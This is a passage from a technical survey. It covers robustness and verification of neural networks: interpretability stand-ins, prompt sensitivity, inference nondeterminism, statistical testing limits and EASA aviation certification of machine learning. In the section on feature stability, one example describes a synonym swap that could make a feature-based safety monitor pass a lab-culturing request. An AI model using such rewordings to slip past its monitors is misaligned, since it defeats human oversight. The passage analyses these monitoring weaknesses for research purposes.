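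Some of the first-layer results look wrong too. For attention mass in GPT-2 at a radius of 0.005, Zhang and colleagues report certificates for 85.4% of cases, although attacks left the mass above the threshold in only 44.8%. A sound verifier can't certify more cases than survive an attack, so if both figures refer to the same cases, at least 40% of all cases have a false certificate. The paper nevertheless presents the higher figure as an advantage of its method. The results for the most-attended token in GPT-2's first layer don't have this problem, because at every radius the certified share is below the share that survived attack.

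### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Attention weights are relatively easy to read because they show directly which tokens a head draws on. The lists of numbers that pass between layers are much harder to read because each number helps represent many features, which is known as superposition. Researchers therefore train a second network whose units are easier to interpret, and read the features from those units.

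The most common kind of stand-in is a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations h at one point in the model, calculates a much longer list of features f, and tries to rebuild h from them:

f = φ(E·h + b),  rebuilt h = D·f + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and φ is a ReLU or a similar function that sets most features to zero. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h accurately with few active features. One autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 turns 768 activations into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active on a typical token. A transcoder has the same form, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it approximates a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the state at one point.

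Another language model usually writes a label for each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. An interpretation of the model's state is a list of these labels, such as "mold growth" or "cultural practices". The list describes the model only to the extent that the stand-in matches the model.

### The top 20 features after a paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these lists stay the same when the wording of a sentence changes. They took sentences from Wikipedia and, in each one, chose a target word that has many meanings. They then changed the text before the target by replacing one word with a synonym from the dictionary database WordNet, replacing every content word with a synonym, or having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. For each version, they recorded the model's activations at the target word.

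They measured the overlap between two lists of top 20 features as the number of shared features divided by the number of different features on the two lists together. If 10 of the 20 are the same, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The figures below are averages over all layers, for five model families:

| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | All content words | Full paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
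| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
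| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.13 means that only about 5 of the 20 features are still on the list. Ladner and Althoff got these figures by drawing a box around the recorded activations, from the lowest to the highest value of each number, and using PGD to search the box for the point where the overlap was smallest. The box includes many combinations of values that no paraphrase produces, much like the impossible camera images in the MetaRoom problems. The figures therefore don't show what happened when the models read the paraphrases, and the overlap for real paraphrases could be a lot higher.

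The same problem affects their most striking example, the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." On the word "culture", four of the top eight features in Gemma 2 concerned biology. Ladner and Althoff present replacing "someone" with "somebody" as enough to remove all four, so that a monitor checking for those features would let the request through. But the replacement only helped to define the box. The activations that removed the biology features came from the search inside it, and the example doesn't show that any sentence a user could type would produce them.

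The table is still useful for comparing stand-ins. With the same version of GPT-2 and the same kinds of change, the overlap after replacing one word with a synonym was 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder and 0.79 for the transcoder. The two read the model at slightly different points, but a difference this large suggests that much of the instability comes from the autoencoder rather than GPT-2. In Gemma 2, the autoencoder was more stable than the transcoder, so neither design is more stable in general.

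### Rare features near the cutoff

Studies that use only real paraphrases also find that features stop responding. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated texts similar to those that activate a feature and checked whether the feature responded. Many features with a clear meaning often failed to respond, and the problem was worse in wider autoencoders, which have more features.

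Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a likely reason in one popular design, the TopK autoencoder, which scores every feature and keeps only the k highest. Suppose k is 3 and four features score 9, 7, 5.1 and 5.0. If a paraphrase lowers the third score by 0.1 and raises the fourth by 0.1, the fourth feature replaces the third, although the model's activations have hardly changed.

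In GPT-2, Huang and colleagues sorted active features by their distance from the cutoff. Of those nearest to it, 94.1% became inactive after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest away. Features active on at least half of all tokens nearly always stayed active. Rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, stayed active about 65% of the time when k was 32 and about 50% when k was 128. Quadrupling the number of features while holding k fixed made almost no difference. Developers usually raise both together, which may be why the instability seemed to come from wider autoencoders.

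Raising k also made the autoencoder better at rebuilding the activations, so a developer who judged it only by that measure would choose the less stable version. An extra training step that keeps active features ranked above competing features improved the stability of rare features by about 9 percentage points. It may be correct for some rare features to drop out, though, because a feature that responds to a particular word should turn off when a paraphrase removes that word.

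In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adding context to a prompt or wrapping it in other text changed the set of active features more than small local edits did. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) found that small changes to a text can alter the features while hardly affecting the model's own activations.

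### The faithfulness gap

A stand-in that listed the same 20 harmless features for every input would be perfectly stable but uninformative, so Ladner and Althoff also measured how closely each stand-in matches the model throughout the box. The faithfulness gap is the smallest δ for which every number in the stand-in's output is within δ of the correct value at every point in the box. For a sparse autoencoder, the correct value is the activation it is trained to reconstruct, and for a transcoder it is the MLP's output.

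The verifier bounds the gap by combining the model's part and the stand-in into a single network that outputs their difference. Bounding the two separately would ignore that both depend on the same input and, as with interval arithmetic, would give far too wide a range.

The calculation is feasible because each stand-in has only one nonlinear layer, though that layer can be very wide. Ladner and Althoff used CORA, one of the tools from the verification competition, and needed a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. The proof gives an upper limit on the gap, and an attack that searches for the largest gap gives a lower limit.

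In GPT-2's layer 1, the proven gap for the sparse autoencoder was below 1, about the same size as the differences Ladner and Althoff saw in the model's own activations when the wording changed. The error in the description can therefore be as large as the change it is meant to describe. The gap was larger in later layers for every model they tested. Looser proofs can't explain all of this increase, because the lower bounds from attacks also rose.

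### Retraining the stand-in

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a form of certified training, this time to shrink the set of errors it could make anywhere in a box. This cut the median certified gap by about 90%.

The improvement is large, but the upper limit on the remaining gap is still about 50, while the boxes at this layer typically have a radius of only 0.7. The true gap may be smaller, but this limit is too loose to show that the autoencoder tracks changes in the model's state on the scale of the boxes.

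Retraining also made the autoencoder worse very close to the original sentence. When Ladner and Althoff gave every sentence a box of the same size, the median certified gap changed as follows:

| Radius of the box | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |

At the smallest radius, the gap nearly tripled, a trade-off much like the one in adversarial training.

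The list of features remained unstable after retraining. The verifier could prove that only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features stay on the list throughout the box. The autoencoder had also become much sparser, with about 14 active features per sentence instead of 74. A list of 20 therefore usually includes some inactive features, which makes the overlap harder to interpret.

### Three reasons for a changed interpretation

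Someone who uses features to monitor a model needs to know whether the list of features changed and, if so, why. The model may be doing something different, in which case the new list could be correct and the problem is in the model. If the model is doing the same thing but an unfaithful stand-in for it shows different features, the monitor needs fixing. It is also possible that the list doesn't change on any real input, but the verifier can't prove that it stays the same.

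Ladner and Althoff mostly blame the model for the fact that the verifier confirms only 2 or 3 features. They point out that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. This is good evidence that GPT-2 is sensitive to wording, and it comes from real sentences rather than points in a box. But the prediction stayed the same in the other 79% of cases, so the figure can't explain why the verifier fails to confirm 17 of the 20 features on a typical sentence.

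Next-token predictions also reflect what happens inside the model imperfectly. When two continuations are almost equally likely, a trivial change can reverse their ranking. A WordNet synonym may fit a different sense of the word, in which case the model should respond differently. Comparing the model's activations at the target word before and after the swap would be a more direct test.

An unfaithful stand-in is easier to identify. The attacks found real points in the box where the stand-in's output was far from the model's. The results of Huang and colleagues show how the way an autoencoder selects features can cause some to drop out.

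Loose bounds also contribute. The verifier checks whether a feature is sure to stay in the top 20 by comparing its lowest possible score with the highest possible scores of competing features. Even if two features always rise and fall together, this check allows for one to rise while the other falls. The faithfulness gap is similarly uncertain. For the sparse autoencoder in Llama 3.2's layer 1, the median gap after one synonym substitution lies between 0.055, which an attack found, and 0.225, the upper bound the verifier proved. After a full paraphrase, the limits are 0.187 and 1.935, so the upper limit is about ten times the lower one.

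All of these proofs also start in the middle of the model. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from the activations they recorded for a handful of paraphrases, so another paraphrase could fall outside it. To cover every allowed rewording, they would have to carry a set of inputs through the model and show that each layer's possible outputs fit inside the next layer's box. They have a plan for this, but at GPT-2's layer 6 the boxes are still about five times too small. They also warn that a faithful stand-in may have too few features to represent something unsafe, in which case a monitor that relies on those features would miss it on every wording.

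## Language models in use: nearly identical prompts and different answers

Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in about a fifth of cases. People who use today's models care mostly about the whole answer, and they rarely phrase a request the same way twice. When two nearly identical prompts get different answers, the model may have responded to the change in the text, or the program running it may have picked some words at random, as most chat products do deliberately. The arithmetic may also have rounded differently, which can change an answer even when the prompt and settings are the same. Each cause needs a different fix, and running each prompt once doesn't show which one was responsible.

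### Typing errors, padding and paraphrases

Early studies found very large effects. Sclar and others showed in 2023 that changing capitalization and spacing could shift scores on multiple-choice and classification tasks. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) notes that this happened regardless of model size. Cao and others found a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, as cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

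In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025. They altered the questions of standard tests in four ways: changing words through typing errors, extra spaces or splits; padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or line breaks; adding text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and paraphrasing with GPT-4o. A language model and three human annotators checked samples, and 99.8% of the versions they judged still contained everything needed to answer the question.

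The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
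| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

For each test, these figures use the most damaging change in the group, so they describe bad cases and not typical ones.

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, which supports Romanou and colleagues' conclusion that commercial models are about as sensitive as open ones. But padding lowered the commercial models' scores by less than 2 points and the open models' by at least 5, so newer models seem steadier against padding. Except for GPT-5, paraphrasing did the models little harm, perhaps because GPT-4o tidied up the questions when it reworded them.

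GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss on three of the most damaging word-level changes from 2.79 points to 2.38. Newer models may behave differently.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, so a model's place on a leaderboard may depend partly on formatting. Changes can also compound, and some pairs lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to about 45%. The four groups do not include reordering the options of a multiple-choice question, but Romanou and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gupta and others in which reordering lowered MMLU scores.

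The position of a change in the prompt can matter too. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compared seven kinds of change on 11 models. In two model families, smaller models reacted more to changes in the second half of the prompt, while larger models reacted more to changes in the first half.

### Changes that an average hides

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each in ten wordings. A model gets 900 questions right in every wording, 30 wrong in every wording, and the other 70 right in half of the wordings. Accuracy could then be 93.5% for every wording, because as some answers change from right to wrong, equally many change from wrong to right. But for those 70 questions, the result for one wording would not reliably predict the result for another.

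Romanou and colleagues measure this as the share of variance in the results that comes from wording. If a fraction p of results are right, the variance is p(1 − p), which here is 0.935 × 0.065 = 0.061. The 70 changeable questions contribute 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0175, or 29% of the total. In their tests, this share was about half for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

In this example, 7% of the questions were enough to produce a share of 29%, so a share of half does not mean that half of the answers change. The team ran each prompt only once, so some of the variation may come from chance or rounding instead of wording.

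### Random choice of words

A language model gives every possible next token a score. A program called a sampler turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. It divides each score by a setting called the temperature, then makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to the power of the result. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the sampler always takes the token with the highest score, which researchers call greedy decoding.

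Random sampling is easy to repeat in principle, because the sampler computes its random numbers from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. But the scores also have to be the same on every run. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, which depends on the server's arithmetic and on how it groups requests.

### Different answers to an identical prompt

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct texts. All the responses had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

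The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The order of additions depends on server load, because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Each processor core can work out whole sums by itself when the batch is large. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. One user's request can therefore change the order of additions used to process another user's request.

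Many engineers had blamed differing answers on processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this plays no part when a model generates text, because the same batch always gives the same result. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the other requests in the batch can also affect which part a token goes through, according to *DiFR* (2025).

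The rounding matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the margin between the two best tokens at 2.6 million positions in the output of three small models. The median margin ranged from 4 to 19 across the models, and a margin of 4 makes the best token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. But at about 1% of positions, the margin was below 0.1. Moving a model to another type of GPU typically shifted the margin by 0.063 when the model used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The choice of token changes if the shift favours the runner-up and is larger than the margin.

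After one token flips, the model continues from a different text, and everything that follows can change. If each token has a chance p of flipping, an answer of L tokens diverges with probability

1 − (1 − p)^L.

In tests by Cooper and colleagues, the chance p of diverging at any given token was roughly 0.2% for the steadiest of the three models. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would diverge about 85% of the time. Between 31% and 100% of the problems in their tests produced different text on at least one of the three GPU types.

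Two different texts can both contain the right answer, as the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace do. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that rounding can also affect accuracy. The researchers ran a reasoning model with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these combinations, its accuracy on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, or almost three problems.

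Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the date changed, and the model generated different text for up to 37.6% of problems. Such differences are easy to mistake for the effects of rounding on the hardware.

### What repeatable answers cost

The most direct fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With this change, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts about Feynman. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a version built into SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. This version also accepts a seed for each request, which makes random sampling repeatable. Its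 developers recommend it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

If even one request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, the whole batch has to use the slower software. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), this cut tokens generated per second by 56%. The LLM-42 system instead generates text with the faster software, checks it against a repeatable run and redoes any part that differs.

These fixes work only on one type of GPU. To get the same text on different types, Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of most additions and did the arithmetic in 32 bits. The texts then differed in only one of 12 combinations of model and test, on 0.08% of problems. LayerCast, an earlier method that also uses 32 bits but does not fix the order, left differences on up to 0.51% of problems and took 1.17 to 3.1 times as long.

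Repeatable answers are not necessarily robust. A near-tie now always goes the same way for a given prompt, but an extra space in the prompt could still reverse it. Repeatability does let a tester attribute any change in the answer to the change in the prompt.

### What counts as a nearby prompt

Image guarantees cover a ball of pixel values. Text has no natural equivalent, because a pixel can become 1% brighter but the smallest possible edit to text inserts, deletes or replaces a whole token. A typing error can also split a word into more tokens. The original and edited prompts then have different lengths, so the usual norms can't measure the distance between them.

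The possible character edits to a prompt can at least be counted. With 100 possible characters, a 200-character prompt has about 40,000 versions that differ by one inserted, deleted or replaced character. If the arithmetic is repeatable and decoding is greedy, a tester can run them all and find out whether any changes the answer on that hardware and software. Two edits give about 800 million versions, which is too many to test for most purposes.

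There is no agreed point at which a rewording stops being a paraphrase. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, had a language model reword questions people might ask a chatbot. The model turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. It also changed "How long will I be contagious?" to "How many years will I be contagious?"

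Which changes to a prompt should be allowed also depends on the task. The team allowed added negations in questions about whether the user was talking to a chatbot, since "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still such a question. They did not allow them in medical queries, where "no pain when straightening knee" means the opposite of the original complaint.

### safeNLP: proofs about boxes of sentences

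Verifiers need a continuous region of inputs, so researchers define one around sentence embeddings. Casadio and others did this for safeNLP, a set of problems in the 2026 verification competition. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into an embedding, and a small network with 128 ReLUs takes 30 numbers as input and classifies the sentence. One version recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries.

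For each such sentence, the designers generated versions with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing. They then computed the smallest box containing the embeddings of all these versions. The verifier has to prove that the network gives the correct label at every point in the box.

Ladner and colleagues report that two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled all 1,080 problems with a limit of 20 seconds each. The tools proved 418 and found counterexamples for the other 662. The designers had trained both networks to resist attacks inside such boxes, yet 61% of the boxes contained a point that the network mislabeled.

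Neither a counterexample nor a proof directly establishes anything about sentences. As with the boxes around GPT-2's activations, a counterexample may match no real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box that the proof covers. If a sentence with a different meaning falls inside that box, the proof guarantees that the network will mislabel it.

Casadio and colleagues measured how many reworded sentences different regions contain. They used the ERAN verifier and a network with ordinary training. In each cell, the first figure is for robot questions and the second is for medical queries.

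| Region | Share of regions proved | Share of reworded sentences inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cubes reaching 0.005 from each sentence | 88.67%, 97.86% | 1.95%, 0.09% |
| Cubes reaching 0.05 from each sentence | 0%, 5% | 38.47%, 28.49% |
| One box for the whole class, trimmed to exclude other sentences | 0%, 0% | 50.91%, 37.13% |

The small cubes score very well on proofs, but for medical queries they contain only 10 of 11,209 reworded sentences. A cube ten times as wide has 10^30 times the volume in 30 dimensions, so the verifier has far more to prove. Boxes drawn around actual rewordings, like those in safeNLP, did better than cubes on both measures.

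A verified classifier of this kind could screen prompts before they reach a larger model, but the guarantee would not cover the larger model's reply. Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks, but it certifies the majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the input, not the model's own answer to the original.

### What 3,000 successful tests establish

For a large language model, the practical alternative to a proof is testing. Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of prompts. The chance that it succeeds on n independent prompts in a row is

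(1 − p)^n.

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent prompts is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the upper limit after n prompts with no failures is about 3/n. A single failure in 3,000 prompts raises the limit to about 0.16%. For a service that handles a million prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day.

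The limit applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the test. Suppose the test prompts contain no typing errors, but a tenth of users' prompts do. The model could pass the test and still fail on all of those, a failure rate of 10%.

The prompts also have to be independent. If a tester fills 30 templates with 100 names each, and whether the model fails depends only on the template, the test gives as much evidence as 30 independent prompts instead of 3,000, and the limit rises to 9.5%. Even with 3,000 independent prompts, the limit doubles to 0.2% if the scorer misses half of the failures.

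Testers can apply the same calculation to variations of a single prompt. If a program draws 3,000 random paraphrases and none changes the answer, testers can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the paraphrases it can produce would change it. But an attacker needs only one that does, and random paraphrases can easily miss it, just as random noise on an image can.

### Estimating rarer failures

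It takes about three million prompts to show in this way that a failure rate is below one in a million. Testers can sometimes use far fewer if they have information beyond whether each test failed.

If the failure is one particular short answer, a tester can calculate the chance of that answer by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, even if the answer never appears in sampling. This can reveal a one-in-a-million chance without a million samples. The method works less well when the failure could be worded in thousands of ways, or when it is likely only on rare prompts that the test leaves out.

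Another way to predict rare flips is to extrapolate from near-ties, which are more common. Cooper and colleagues found that below a margin of 0.1, halving the margin roughly halves the number of positions that fall under it. For LayerCast, which typically shifts the margin by only about 0.00002, this implies roughly one flip per million tokens.

Across 18 combinations of model, test and method, the measured rates of divergence ranged from 0.08% to 100% of problems, and the median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.5. That is a good result for such rare events, but the prediction depends on knowing exactly what causes a flip and being able to measure the margin. For most harmful answers, nobody knows of an equivalent margin.

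Testers can also concentrate on prompts where failures are more likely and then correct for how rare those prompts are. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks about a certain drug, and the model fails on 30 of 3,000 such prompts. That is a 1% failure rate, so failures on this subject affect about one in a million prompts overall. The estimate leaves out failures on every other subject, so the tester has to know which prompts are likely to cause failures. The network's gradients can help find them. In the experiments on small transformers in *Low probability estimation*, the best estimators used gradients to find inputs that made a rare output more likely.

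## Aircraft approval and the EU AI Act: what evidence the rules ask for

Showing that a language model fails on fewer than one prompt in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Aviation authorities set a far stricter target for large aeroplanes, where a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Authorities therefore ask for evidence that developers built and checked the software with a level of care that matches the harm it could do, rather than for a measured failure rate.

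### Requirements, code and assurance levels

DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft. Engineers first work out the worst effect each failure could have. The severity of that effect determines the software's development assurance level (DAL), which determines how much evidence the developers have to produce.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | What the tests must exercise |
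| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Every condition in every decision, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | No set share of the code |
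| E | None | None | Nothing |

The target rates apply to the whole system, including its hardware.

Suppose a warning has to sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones and write code for each. They link every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test. A reviewer can then look for requirements that were never implemented, and for code with no matching requirement, which might do something nobody intended.

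A network's weights don't fit this scheme. Engineers can link the requirement "recognise a red light" to the whole network but not to particular weights, because nearly every weight contributes to nearly every answer. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because the program that runs a network mostly repeats a few lines that multiply and add. A single image runs almost all of that code, and would do so even if the weights were random.

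The European Union Aviation Safety Agency raised the same difficulty in a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, writing that it may be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts (EASA, 2026). Christensen and colleagues point out another problem, which is that developers build machine learning systems by repeated trial, whereas DO-178C calls for a fixed sequence of phases with documents for each.

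### EASA's substitute for tracing

EASA has set out its approach in a series of non-binding concept papers, which give applicants an early view of what it is likely to ask for. EASA (2026) released the newest, Proposed Issue 3, in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, to symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge), and to systems that operate with a person far away or with nobody present.

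According to mefby's blog post on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims instead to keep the uncertainty within known bounds. Engineers can't trace a network's answer to a line of code that somebody wrote for it, so the operational design domain (ODD) serves as a "proxy" for tracing. They can show that the input fell within the ODD, the conditions for which they collected data and tested the network. For a camera that helps an aircraft land, the ODD might list the types of runway, the distances, the light and the weather.

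Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, with requirements going down one side and the matching checks going up the other. EASA adds a second V, which makes a W:

1. In the first V, developers write requirements for the data, collect and check the data, train the network, and test it on data kept out of training.
2. In the second V, they convert the trained network into a version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, and then test that version.

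Under Proposed Issue 3, the depth of most of this work still depends on the assurance level. According to mefby, EASA proposes to lower the required level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. Conventional certification gives no such credit, so developers of a network that performs well but is hard to verify would have a strong interest in this rule.

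### Generalisation

EASA finalised the previous edition, Issue 2, in March 2024. It contains numbered objectives, each with suggested ways for an applicant to meet it. Objectives LM-04 and LM-14 concern the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its expected error on new data. The applicant should propose a limit on the gap and check it on test data.

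One classical limit that EASA prints is

gap < √( (d × log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The quantity d, called the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. Suppose d is 100,000, which is small for a neural network, n is a million and δ is 5%. The limit is then 0.55. A network with a training error of 1% could have an error of 56% on new data without breaking it.

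EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large to be useful, and points to others that are calculated from the test set and don't depend on the network's complexity. With 100,000 fresh test examples, a standard limit of this kind implies, with 95% confidence, that the true error is at most 0.4 percentage points above the measured error. This is useful, but it describes average error, not what happens when one particular input changes slightly.

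### The wording on small input changes

Three other objectives cover perturbations, and EASA's terms for them are easy to confuse with those in the research literature.

In **LM-12**, EASA asks the applicant to verify "the stability of the trained model, covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD". The constituent is the part of the system that contains the network. EASA means stability under "fluctuations in the data input (e.g. noise on sensors)", and the checks should include both normal and unusual cases.

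**LM-13** calls for verification of "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions". EASA suggests testing with snow and fog, with inputs from outside the ODD, and with "adversarial" cases that don't come from the requirements but might disrupt the network's behavior.

Under **LM-11**, the applicant should analyse how much the result of training depends on errors in the training data, the random starting weights and similar factors.

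Local robustness therefore falls under "stability" when the perturbation is ordinary sensor noise, and under "robustness" when it was found by deliberate search. None of the three objectives specifies a perturbation radius or the share of inputs that must pass. Applicants have to propose both, ideally based on measurements of how much their sensors vary.

Under LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but "limited to local evaluations". The one use it describes there is to search with a solver for inputs that fool the network and add them to the training data. This does not prove that the network behaves correctly. LM-12 covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), which is much larger than the small regions around test inputs that local evaluations check. Developers can cover the whole ODD when the network has few input variables, as Damour and colleagues did with Safety Nets. With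 hundreds of input variables, they would have to rely on testing for most of the domain.

LM-11 can also require more than accuracy figures. An applicant who compared only the standard accuracy of Le and Cao's networks would have judged their training very stable, even though the networks' certified accuracy varied widely with the random seed.

EASA comes closest to requiring formal methods in IMP-06, an objective about converting a trained network to run on the aircraft's computer. Developers may, for example, store the weights with fewer digits so that the network fits. They must then verify that the network still has the properties they established before the conversion. EASA expects this to require "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)". It also says that graphics processors will need their own guidance, partly because their timing can vary.

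### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Development explainability gives engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators the technical detail they need about how the system reached its results. Operational explainability gives users the right amount of information at the right moment.

A pilot who receives the advisory "strong right" might need to know where the intruder is and whether the sensors are working. A list of active features would distract the pilot, but an engineer investigating why the advisory changed between two nearly identical states might need it.

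Mechanistic interpretability could contribute to the first kind, but the second kind can succeed without describing the network's computation. Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in a contest that EASA held in September 2026, intends its cockpit assistant to make its reasoning traceable to the crew (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A crew may find this reasoning useful for checking a recommendation, but the developers would need separate evidence that it matches what the system computed.

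### A network that estimates remaining life

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, has worked with EASA on a more ordinary network, which uses recent sensor measurements to estimate how much longer a component, such as a bearing, will last. Airlines could use it to replace parts when they are worn instead of at fixed intervals. Collins submitted three versions of the estimator to the verification competition in 2022, and published a joint report with EASA on formal methods for this kind of network in 2023.

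How much evidence the estimator needs depends on how people use its output. In its September 2026 paper, EASA says a tool may not need qualification, a formal approval for its use, if somebody fully and independently checks its output. A wrong estimate does little harm if mechanics inspect the bearing anyway, but if the estimate replaces the inspection, one that is too high could leave a worn bearing in service.

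The competition problems used three kinds of property. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

- **Robustness.** Small changes in the readings should not change the estimate much. If the estimate is 100 hours, a verifier might have to prove that it stays between 90 and 110.
- **Monotonicity.** If the readings show more wear, the estimate should not go up.
- **Range.** Readings within certain limits should give an estimate within certain limits. A nearly new bearing should never get an estimate of 5 hours, for example.

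No single property is enough. A network that always returned 100 hours would be perfectly robust and would never break the monotonicity rule, but it would fail a range property for badly worn bearings.

The robustness problems varied 2 to 16 of the networks' 400 to 800 input readings by 5% to 40% and kept the rest fixed. Real sensor noise affects all the readings at once, so a proof for 16 readings doesn't cover it. A verifier also couldn't check every possible input by dividing the input space into boxes, because splitting the range of each of 400 inputs into just ten steps gives 10^400 boxes. Real readings are related to one another and fill only a small part of that space, but nobody has an exact description of that part.

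The monotonicity problems were also local. The verifier started from one set of readings, allowed some to shift by 5% to 20% in the direction of more wear, and checked that the estimate never rose above its starting value. Suppose the estimate starts at 100 hours, falls to 90 after a small shift and rises to 95 after a larger one. The network would pass the check because both later values are below 100, even though its estimate rose by 5 hours as wear increased.

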